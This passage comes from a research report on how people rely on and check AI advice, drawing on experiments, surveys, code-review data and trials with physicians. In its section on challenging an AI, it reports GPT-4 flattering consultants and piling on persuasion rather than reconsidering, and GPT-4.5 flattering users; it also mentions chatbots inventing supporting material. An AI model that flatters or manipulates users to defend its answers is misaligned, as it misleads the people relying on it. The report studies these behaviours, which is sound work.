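| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single confident mistake had no reliable effect on bets. After five or more such mistakes, people's judgements improved again by the end, but their bets barely rose. They seem to have relearned how to read the AI's confidence without regaining their willingness to bet on it. Some caution was reasonable, because nobody had told them that the run of mistakes had ended. But it also cost them money, because by then they had seen dozens of answers in which the AI's confidence was an excellent guide.

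This is the best evidence here that people revise how they interpret an adviser's confidence, which is what we would expect if they judge advisers by their record. But the AI's percentages were unusually informative and the feedback was immediate. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so "slow recovery" means slow over 45 questions, not over weeks. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions.

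Distrust also spread to other types of question. When the confident mistakes were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. The office worker might similarly doubt a chatbot's arithmetic after it misread a contract. Her doubt would be justified if the same weakness affected both tasks, but she has no easy way to find out.

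### Advice of unknown quality

People can also use an AI for a long time without learning how good it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people in the United States look at 160 photographs of faces. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the published procedure includes no feedback after each round.

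The AI was right 76% of the time. People's estimates were on the correct side of 21 in 62% of cases before they saw its advice and 66% afterwards. They left their estimate unchanged in 79% of rounds, and 32 people never changed one. Even after seeing the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI. The way people revised their estimates did not change noticeably over the 160 rounds, so they did not learn to use the AI better through practice alone.

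This is underreliance, whereas Jones and colleagues found that people followed a bad assistant too readily. The results could differ because the age recommendations came without reasons, like the static hints that persuaded few people in Experiment 3, and because everyone could form their own impression of a face.

Describing the AI's accuracy did not help much either. The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and showed them in every round how often it recognised people over and under 21. These participants revised their estimates in much the same way as those who were not given this information. One reason may be that the information did not surprise them much. At the end, participants who had received it estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had not.

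Participants who knew the AI's hit rates could in principle have calculated how far to adjust their estimates. The AI labeled 82.5% of people who were over 21, and 30% of people who were not, as "over 21". If its mistakes are unrelated to what the participant noticed in the photograph, that label should multiply the participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 0.825 ÷ 0.30 = 2.75. The table compares this rule with how participants in both groups responded to the label.

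| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Estimate after applying the rule | People's average revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | 69% | About 53% |

People moved too little when they were unsure and, by this rule, too much when they were nearly certain. The large moves may have been sensible, though, because someone who is right 62% of the time shouldn't often be 97.5% sure. The small moves are harder to defend, since an unsure person has the most to gain from advice.

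Earlier research also suggests that knowing an AI's accuracy is not enough for people to rely on it appropriately. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that both stated and observed accuracy affect trust. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but this did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system.

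### Why feedback at work is weaker

In the experiments that gave feedback on each answer, people learned within seconds whether the answer was right, from a source they had no reason to doubt. At work, feedback often comes late. By the time the office worker learns the true notice period, she may have forgotten how sure the chatbot sounded, and she may be using a different model. Jones and colleagues had to change models themselves because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before their last experiment. They found that its replacement, GPT-5, flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. Someone who had learned to interpret the old model's manner would have had to learn again with the new one.

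Feedback is incomplete because users never find out about many of the mistakes. For example, a user might act on 100 of a chatbot's answers, of which 20 are wrong, but only 5 of those cause trouble that she hears about. If she assumes the other 95 were right, she will believe the chatbot is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

Even a prompt result may have causes other than the advice. Chen and Sadeh (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, followed 51 gig drivers as they used an AI tool that recommended work schedules. A driver who follows a good recommendation can still have a bad day, because earnings depend on much besides the schedule. If good schedules added $10 a day on average and daily earnings had a standard deviation of $40, a driver comparing days when she followed the tool with days when she didn't would need about 128 of each before the expected gain was twice its standard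 error. She might well form an opinion of the tool after a week of each, when she would still have almost no evidence of whether it helped.

Finally, people may see results only for advice they followed. If the office worker rejects a hedged answer and leaves the question open, she may never find out whether the answer was right. An invented example shows how this selection changes what she can learn.

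Two colleagues use the same chatbot, whose hedged answers are right 70% of the time. Each acts on a hedged answer only if she thinks it has at least a 60% chance of being right, and each learns the outcome only when she acts. The first colleague starts by believing that hedged answers are right 90% of the time. She acts on the next 20, finds that 14 were right, and lowers her estimate towards 70%. The second starts at 40%, so she acts on none of the 20 and never learns how many were right. Her estimate stays at 40%, and she will keep discarding about 14 right answers in every 20.

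Both colleagues would act on hedged answers if they knew how accurate those answers were, but only the first can find out. Feedback of this kind can correct too much trust but not too little, because people who don't act on the answers don't learn whether they were right. It can also make a reasonable user distrustful. If the first colleague's policy is to give up on hedged answers after two mistakes in the first three, there is a 22% chance that she will give up on this chatbot and never see the later answers that would have changed her mind.

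People who see results only for the AI advice they act on can misjudge the AI's overall quality as well as how reliable its confidence is. Someone who acts only on confident answers may learn exactly how often those are right but learn nothing about how often the hedged ones are.

### Training and practice

People could practise judging when to rely on an AI instead of waiting for feedback. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to bring people's confidence in their own answers into line with their accuracy. They report that this improved the performance of people working with AI and made some aspects of their reliance more rational. This makes sense, because people who overrate their own answers will reject too many of the AI's.

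The experiments on feedback offer no evidence that such gains last or carry over to other tools and tasks. Jones and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin, and Dhuliawala and colleagues each measured reliance within a single session, with no later test. The clearest example of learning from one kind of question affecting another comes from the betting game, where distrust spread between mathematics and trivia and lowered people's bets on answers they had no reason to doubt.

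An employer could avoid some of the weaknesses of workplace feedback by having staff judge a chatbot's answers about old contracts whose terms the employer already knows. It could then tell them whether each answer was right, including the ones they rejected. It could also include enough hedged answers to limit the effect of chance. If hedged answers are right 60% of the time, at least 80% of them will be right in about a third of samples of five, but in fewer than 1% of samples of fifty. Staff would then know how reliable that chatbot's hedged answers were on that kind of contract, until the developer changed the model.

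## How often workers check AI output, and why they do not

In the experiments, researchers recorded whether people clicked a link or changed an answer. Nobody keeps such a record in an ordinary office, so if the office worker opens the contract to confirm "90 days", only she knows. Evidence about checking at work therefore comes mostly from workers' own reports and from a few kinds of work, such as programming, where a check leaves a trace in software.

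### Two surveys that found 66%

The best-known figure comes from a University of Melbourne survey that the consulting firm KPMG helped to fund, in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). The survey covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*) and was conducted between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*).

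Workers said how often they had done various things, and the 66% includes everyone who did not answer "never".

| What workers had done | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Put in less effort because they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Made mistakes at work because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

The 24% who answered "rarely" may check nearly everything. If every worker had a 98% chance of checking each output, about 66% of them would have skipped at least one check after 54 outputs, so even a very careful workforce could produce the headline figure. The 42% is a better guide to how many people regularly skip checks, though "sometimes" could mean once a day to one worker and once a month to another.

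A chart from the same survey appears to show that 56% of workers say that, before using AI output, they verify its accuracy most of the time or always. Only 34% said they had never relied on AI output without evaluating it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% of workers usually verify AI output but have relied on it at least once without evaluating it.

Workers with AI training show the same overlap. They were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63%, against 46%), a broad category that includes breaking company policy. They were also more likely to say that they regularly engage critically with AI (53%, against 40%). Both figures can be high in the same group because the first counts anyone who has ever lapsed, while the second counts habits. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that people under-report their lapses even in an anonymous survey,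 in which case the true figures for complacent use would be higher.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) also reports 66%, using a different method. In July 2026, the research organisation surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks. They came from a panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by sampling addresses. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. They left only 6% entirely unchanged, so they made minor edits to about 60%.

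This figure describes edits to outputs, not how many workers checked them. The office worker might open the contract, confirm that the notice period is 90 days, and send the chatbot's summary unchanged. Or she might rewrite a stiff sentence but leave the wrong notice period in it. The survey would count the first summary as unchanged and the second as edited, though she checked only the first. The small edits do suggest that people read most of what they used.

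### What people say they usually do

Other researchers sometimes repeat the Melbourne figure as if it described a habit. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites it as the share of employees who rely on AI output without verifying it. The paper also cites an index from the consulting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI content, far below the 56% in the Melbourne survey. EY also sells advice about AI, so its figure is better treated as a reason to look for more data than as an estimate.

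Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, whether they verify what ChatGPT tells them. Of these, 38% said they always do, 51% selectively, and 11% never. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter were students, so the percentages may not hold for workers in general.

Some participants who said they always verify answers also admitted relying uncritically on AI-written summaries. They may think verification is for facts from the internet, and that a summary of their own document, like the one that gave the office worker the figure of 90 days, needs less checking.

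### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked about specific tasks people had done with it instead of general habits. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 examples analysed, or 59%.

Critical thinking here includes setting a goal and rewording a prompt, as well as judging the result. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing an answer with an outside source. One nurse, for example, checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 described looking up the sources the AI cited. Participants chose what to write about, so these counts show what kinds of checks people make but not how often.

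Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone who would otherwise report it 59% of the time, that would mean a drop to about 42%. The odds were 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in one's own ability and 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for these task-by-task ratings.

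These figures could have several explanations. Faith in AI may make people careless, but checking may also lower confidence, because workers who check often find mistakes that those who never check would miss. The kind of task could also affect both confidence and checking. People may be confident that a chatbot can correct their spelling and see little in the result to think about. The analysis separated creative tasks from requests for information or advice, but it did not measure how difficult each task was. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

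The survey also relied on self-reports, and participants sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it, especially when they liked the AI's answer. They gave their opinion of the tool as a whole, which may not depend on how sure any one reply sounded. The survey therefore can't show whether a flat "90 days" discourages checking more than a hedged one.

### What conversation logs can and cannot see

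Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 chatbot replies, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. An AI model sorted the users' messages in these pairs. In 28.7%, the user either asked for support, as in "Are you sure?", or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

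The logs do not record whether anyone clicked a source or looked something up elsewhere. If the office worker opened the contract, found that the chatbot was right and asked her next question, she would count as having accepted the answer without scrutiny. If she found that it was wrong and said so, she would count as having challenged it. If she read "90 days" and closed the window, she would not count at all, because the researchers could use only replies that the user answered. The true rate of checking could therefore be higher than 28.7%, because the logs miss some checks, or lower, because the data probably exclude many people who took the answer and left.

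The users had also chosen to share their conversations, and many were not at work. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the AI model's "checking or challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed.

The differences between conversations are more informative than the average. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five relevant exchanges. In the tenth with the most scrutiny, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the replies. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. People may question technical answers more because they soon find out when a fix doesn't work. Whether a reply expressed uncertainty made only a small difference to how often users checked it.

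The replies also gave users few sources to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Correcting for errors in detecting these appeals lowers the ratio of replies with appeals to replies with links from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some links that users saw may also be missing from the saved records. Still, a user who wants to check a claim made "according to the official guidance" will often have to find the guidance herself.

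### Why people don't check

Lee and colleagues counted the obstacles to critical thinking that their 319 participants described in their own words.

| Obstacle | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| They trusted the AI or relied on it for the task | 83 |
| They could not inspect the answer, for example for lack of knowledge | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| They had no time | 44 |
| The AI's output was only a side matter | 14 |
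| Checking was not part of their job | 11 |

Another 72 participants said they had trouble improving an answer, even when they could see that something was wrong with it. One asked a chatbot to fix an error in his code, but it kept recommending the same wrong solution.

Most of these reasons make sense if people weigh the cost of a check against what it might save:

expected saving = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake

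Suppose the office worker thinks there is a 20% chance that "90 days" is wrong. If it is wrong, reading the contract has a 90% chance of revealing the mistake, which would take ten hours to fix if she missed it. Checking therefore saves an average of 0.20 × 0.90 × 10 = 1.8 hours. If reading the contract takes one hour, she should read it.

Each of the main reasons for not checking changes one of these numbers. If she trusts the chatbot and puts the chance of a mistake at 5%, the expected saving falls to 27 minutes. If the clause is so hard to follow that she would notice only 30% of mistakes, it falls to 36 minutes. If the task is trivial, a mistake would waste less time. If she expects a colleague to catch 80% of the mistakes she lets through, the expected saving is only about 22 minutes. In each case, given what she believes, she would be right to skip an hour's reading.

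Some of those beliefs are hard to correct, though. Workers may think a mistake is unlikely partly because they have not looked for one. And if the colleague in turn assumes that she has read the contract, neither of them will check it. One of Lee and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT to write marketing material and left verification to another part of the team. This is reasonable as long as those colleagues know they are responsible for it.

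Lack of time can stop workers from making even a worthwhile check. A sales representative with a daily quota said they used AI to save time and didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". Checking can also use up the time that AI was meant to save. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it tended to invent material that supported his argument, which he then had to spend time verifying. In the Melbourne survey, workers who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was 0.31, so strain accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use. Like Lee and colleagues' results, this doesn't show which causes which.

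Lack of knowledge can make people either less or more likely to check AI output. Many of Lee and colleagues' participants gave it as an obstacle to checking, but one of Ryser and colleagues' participants was more likely to verify answers they could not judge from memory. Both make sense, because someone who doesn't know the usual notice period has more reason to open the contract but may not understand the clause when she finds it.

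### When output grows faster than reviewers

Programmers formally check one another's work through pull requests. A developer proposes a change to shared code, and a colleague normally reads and approves it before it is added. The software records each step, so researchers can see how checking changes when AI increases the amount of work to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early 2025 level. The number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

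People were checking more code than before, although these percentages make it look as if they were checking less. The table applies the percentages to a starting base of 100 pull requests and assumes that all the changes cover the same period.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

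Reviewers handled more than twice as many changes, but the number that nobody reviewed still grew ninefold. A survey question about whether people had ever accepted AI work without reading it would not measure either increase.

Reviews may also have become less thorough. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled and accounted for most of the extra review load. A silent approval could mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or that she barely looked. But after the company set its target, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and merging. Reviewers apparently did not approve all AI code without scrutiny, and the company kept up mainly by having work bypass them.

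Code outside companies shows a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people whose work got little review rather than from a general tendency to review AI code less.

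*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers who had a lot of code to review. The growing volume of code can tire reviewers and lead them to review superficially or not at all. Developers also used AI to help them review, for example to explain a change or to decide which parts to focus on. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

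Checking rates among software developers may overstate how often workers in other jobs check AI output. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, and code review has a second person look at it. An office worker who relies on AI summaries of contracts has no such system. If she gets busier and stops opening some of the contracts, there will be no record of which ones she skipped.

### What people do instead of a full check

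Many people check an answer by asking themselves whether it looks right. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study verified answers only when they seemed wrong or unclear, and another followed a gut instinct. This takes almost no effort, but it misses plausible errors. If a contract sets a notice period of 60 days, a worker checking this way would notice an answer of 900 days but miss one of 90, which is also an ordinary notice period. Chatbots are good at producing plausible answers, so many of their mistakes will go unnoticed.

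A more deliberate approach is to check only what matters most. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on what might happen if it was wrong. But this requires people to know the stakes in advance. The office worker may think the renewal date is a minor detail and realize it mattered only when the contract renews for another year.

Checking a few details at random avoids having to guess which ones matter, but it misses many errors. Suppose a summary contains 20 details, two of which are wrong, and the office worker looks up five of them. There is a 55% chance that all five will be right. If they are, she may send the whole summary with more confidence than before.

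People also ask the AI whether it is sure, which Biswas and Lin counted as a form of checking. This takes seconds, but the second answer comes from the same system as the first. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and when asked again it repeats 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A repeated answer is then 84% likely to be right, only slightly above the original 80%. A changed answer is more useful as a warning, because the original was wrong in 60% of those cases. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants asked a different AI tool instead, which helps to the extent that the two tools make different mistakes.

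Finally, people pass AI output on to colleagues and leave the checking to them. Lockey and Gillespie use the term "workslop" for AI-generated material that looks good but does little to advance the task. They cite a survey by BetterUp Labs, part of a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab, in which 40% of US workers said they had received workslop from colleagues in the past month. Each case took almost two hours to sort out. Recipients were judging whether AI had produced the material, so the 40% is a rough guide at best, but the survey suggests that some of the time senders save becomes work for their colleagues.

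The recipient may not know there is anything to check. In the Melbourne survey, 61% of workers who used AI had at some point avoided revealing it, and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. If the chatbot tells the office worker "I'm not sure, but it may be 90 days" and she writes "90 days" in an email, her manager can't tell that the answer was uncertain or that it came from a chatbot, and may assume she read the contract.

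The same thing can happen between a firm and its client. Lockey and Gillespie write that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia formally apologised for multiple AI-generated errors in a report it had prepared for the federal government for A$440,000. They do not describe how the firm had reviewed the report or who found the errors, but the errors evidently got past the people who prepared it. A client who has paid for expert work has less reason to look for invented material than someone reading a chatbot's reply.

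## Whether professionals' checks catch AI errors

Checking the contract protects the office worker only if it reveals the chatbot's mistake. She might misread the same clause the chatbot misread and become more confident in its answer of "90 days." A lawyer should do better because he knows how such clauses work. Researchers have tested how much such expertise protects people by planting mistakes in the advice an AI gives to doctors.

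### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. They meant the errors to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

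Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

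These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the diagnosis. They would still have reached the right diagnosis in between 54% and 62% of the flawed cases, though they may not have caught the error each time. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right diagnoses probably came from physicians who never saw the wrong advice.

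KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes the 14 points as a loss relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice. The trial measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians given flawed advice would have done better alone.

Lack of time is not an obvious explanation, since the physicians had 12.5 minutes per case on average. Physicians in an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), spent about nine minutes per case, though the cases and the doctors were different.

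Long experience helps professionals catch AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
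|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists lost 37 points and the least experienced lost 60. They had good reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. A system with the 70% accuracy of the later suggestions would get ten in a row right only 3% of the time.

A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether cues could help doctors notice which advice to doubt. Seventy-two physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. The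 ratings averaged the assessments of three AI models from other families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the errors did about as much damage as in the first trial, the cues offset roughly half of it. This is encouraging because the cues could differ between right and wrong advice, as a well-placed hedge does. But the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and give it a green light.

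Both trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on AI diagnosis comes from such cases or from structured tasks. In a real consultation, a doctor can ask the patient another question or order a test, which might reveal that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

### Asking the AI to defend its answer

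A professional who doubts an answer can also challenge the AI. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants did this, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Seventy-two Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions.

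When challenged, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics and analysis to support its first recommendation. If a consultant pressed further, it also apologized, flattered the consultant and gave assurances that it had worked carefully, but it kept the same recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly references to "we".

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be only those who tried to validate the answers. Walsh describes how GPT-4 replied, which doesn't establish how many consultants changed their minds. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. If it had none, a consultant who was persuaded to accept GPT-4's choice may not have been mistaken. Newer models may also concede more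 readily, or too readily.

An AI's defence of its own answer is weak evidence even when its tone is modest. Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot how much notice her company must give under a contract, and it answers "90 days", mistakenly using the clause that binds the supplier. When she asks it to justify the figure, it works from the same contract, with its first answer already in the conversation. If it still treats the supplier's clause as the relevant one, it can quote that clause accurately and explain why the answer is 90 days. Both replies then depend on the same reading of the contract, and a correct answer would have come with an equally fluent defence.

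Her confidence should therefore hardly rise, just as when a chatbot repeats an answer after she asks whether it is sure. Suppose she thinks "90 days" is 80% likely to be right, and the chatbot backs down as rarely as the models in Jones and colleagues' experiments did. If it repeats its answer, the probability should rise to 81%. If instead a lawyer reads the contract and gives the same answer, the probability should rise to at least 94%, provided the lawyer is also right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the chatbot's.

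A person who asks a chatbot to defend its answer may treat the defence as independent evidence, as she would a lawyer's opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this kind of mistake correlation neglect, which means counting overlapping evidence twice in the belief that it is independent. In its mathematical model, a person combines an AI's advice with her own knowledge, and some of the information is in both. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, double counting makes her decisions worse than they would be without the AI. An AI's answer and its defence of that answer overlap far more than the moderate amount in that result.

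Challenging an AI's answer can still help a professional if it leads her to something she can check elsewhere, such as the clause a figure came from. Walsh likewise recommends that companies train employees to check facts outside the chat.

### Less effort, but too little weight

The physicians and radiologists followed wrong advice too often. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checked less when an AI seemed confident, yet still gave its answer too little weight. The participants were 1,501 members of the US public, not professionals. Each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. Alongside each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct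 answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

When the AI gave a statement a 100% chance of being true, participants spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI gave 50%. Saving time this way was sensible because the AI's confidence did indicate how likely it was to be right. In a second experiment, showing the AI's probabilities reduced overall effort by only 9% to 11% and did little to reduce the quality of what people found out for themselves.

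The larger problem was how participants used their findings. Whenever the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had agreed with it. In the second experiment, for example, participants correctly classified 78% of a group of statements that the AI rated 81% likely to be true on average. For a group that the AI rated 24% likely to be true, they classified 73% correctly, while always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time.

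Both findings can hold because a person can put little effort into a check and still give its result too much weight. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true. Because the AI is confident, a fact-checker only glances at one search result, which suggests that the statement is false. If such glances are right 65% of the time, she should lower the probability to 83% and still answer "true". But if she believes they are right 95% of the time, she will lower it to 32% and overrule the AI.

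Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people erred mostly by overrating their own information. Correcting that bias alone would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their underuse of the AI's probabilities. Statements that people reported as certainly false were true 29% of the time.

Professionals may err differently from amateurs. In a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, radiologists' main problem was distrust of the AI. On a scale where 1 is the ideal weight, they gave the AI's prediction 0.26 and their own reading 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. The radiologists' distrust is hard to reconcile with the mammogram experiment, in which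 radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. That experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may explain part of the difference.

### Dividing the work

A reviewer who overrules an AI too readily can make the final answers less accurate. Suppose she catches half of the AI's mistakes but also changes 8% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 90 of 100 true-or-false questions right, she corrects 5 answers and spoils about 7, so the total falls to 88. If it gets only 60 right, she corrects 20 and spoils about 5, so the total rises to 75. She should therefore review the second set but not the first, even though she checks both equally well.

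Agarwal and colleagues used their data to arrive at a similar division of labour. The AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people, who saw the AI's probabilities, decided the rest. They tested this arrangement against others.

| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
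| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probabilities | 74.9% |

With people's help, the best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. It also cut the average human time per statement by more than half, because people never saw the cases where the AI was confident. Showing people the AI's probabilities on the remaining cases made almost no difference, since a probability of 55% is of little use to someone who can run a search.

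In an August 2026 version, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. The best division of labour would send 13.9% of them to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the AI's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The researchers inspected 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

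The division works because the AI's confidence is numerical and the researchers corrected it against known answers. An employer who sorted chatbot replies by whether they sounded sure could not count on the same result. If a chatbot states most of its wrong answers without hedging, the reviewers would never see those errors.

### When a check is worth its cost

If a check rarely spoils a right answer, as when the office worker reads a clear clause, she should make it when the expected saving, calculated as before, exceeds the cost. Rearranging that rule gives the chance of error at which a check begins to pay:

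break-even chance of error = cost of checking ÷ (chance of catching it × harm avoided)

In the earlier example, an hour's reading would reveal 90% of mistakes and could save ten hours. The break-even point is 1 ÷ (0.9 × 10), or about 11%, so she should do the reading if she thinks the chatbot's chance of being wrong is higher than that.

Confident wording can change how likely she thinks a mistake is, but not how long the contract is or what a missed deadline costs. Suppose she thinks a confident answer has an 8% chance of being wrong and a hedged one has a 35% chance. The table keeps the cost and quality of the check the same and varies the harm.

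| Harm from a mistake | Break-even chance of error | After a flat answer | After a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 56% | Don't check | Don't check |
| 10 hours | 11% | Don't check | Check |
| 100 hours | 1.1% | Check | Check |

The wording changes her decision only in the middle row. When little depends on the answer, checking even a doubtful one isn't worth an hour's reading. When a lot depends on it, she should check unless she has evidence that fewer than about one in 90 unhedged answers are wrong, and a confident tone isn't evidence of that.

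In the middle row, whether she decides well depends on how often the chatbot's unhedged answers are wrong. If they are wrong 8% of the time, she is right not to check. If they are wrong 18% of the time, an hour's reading would save her 1.6 hours on average, so she loses an average of about 37 minutes each time she skips it. She would reason the same way and feel equally sensible in both cases.

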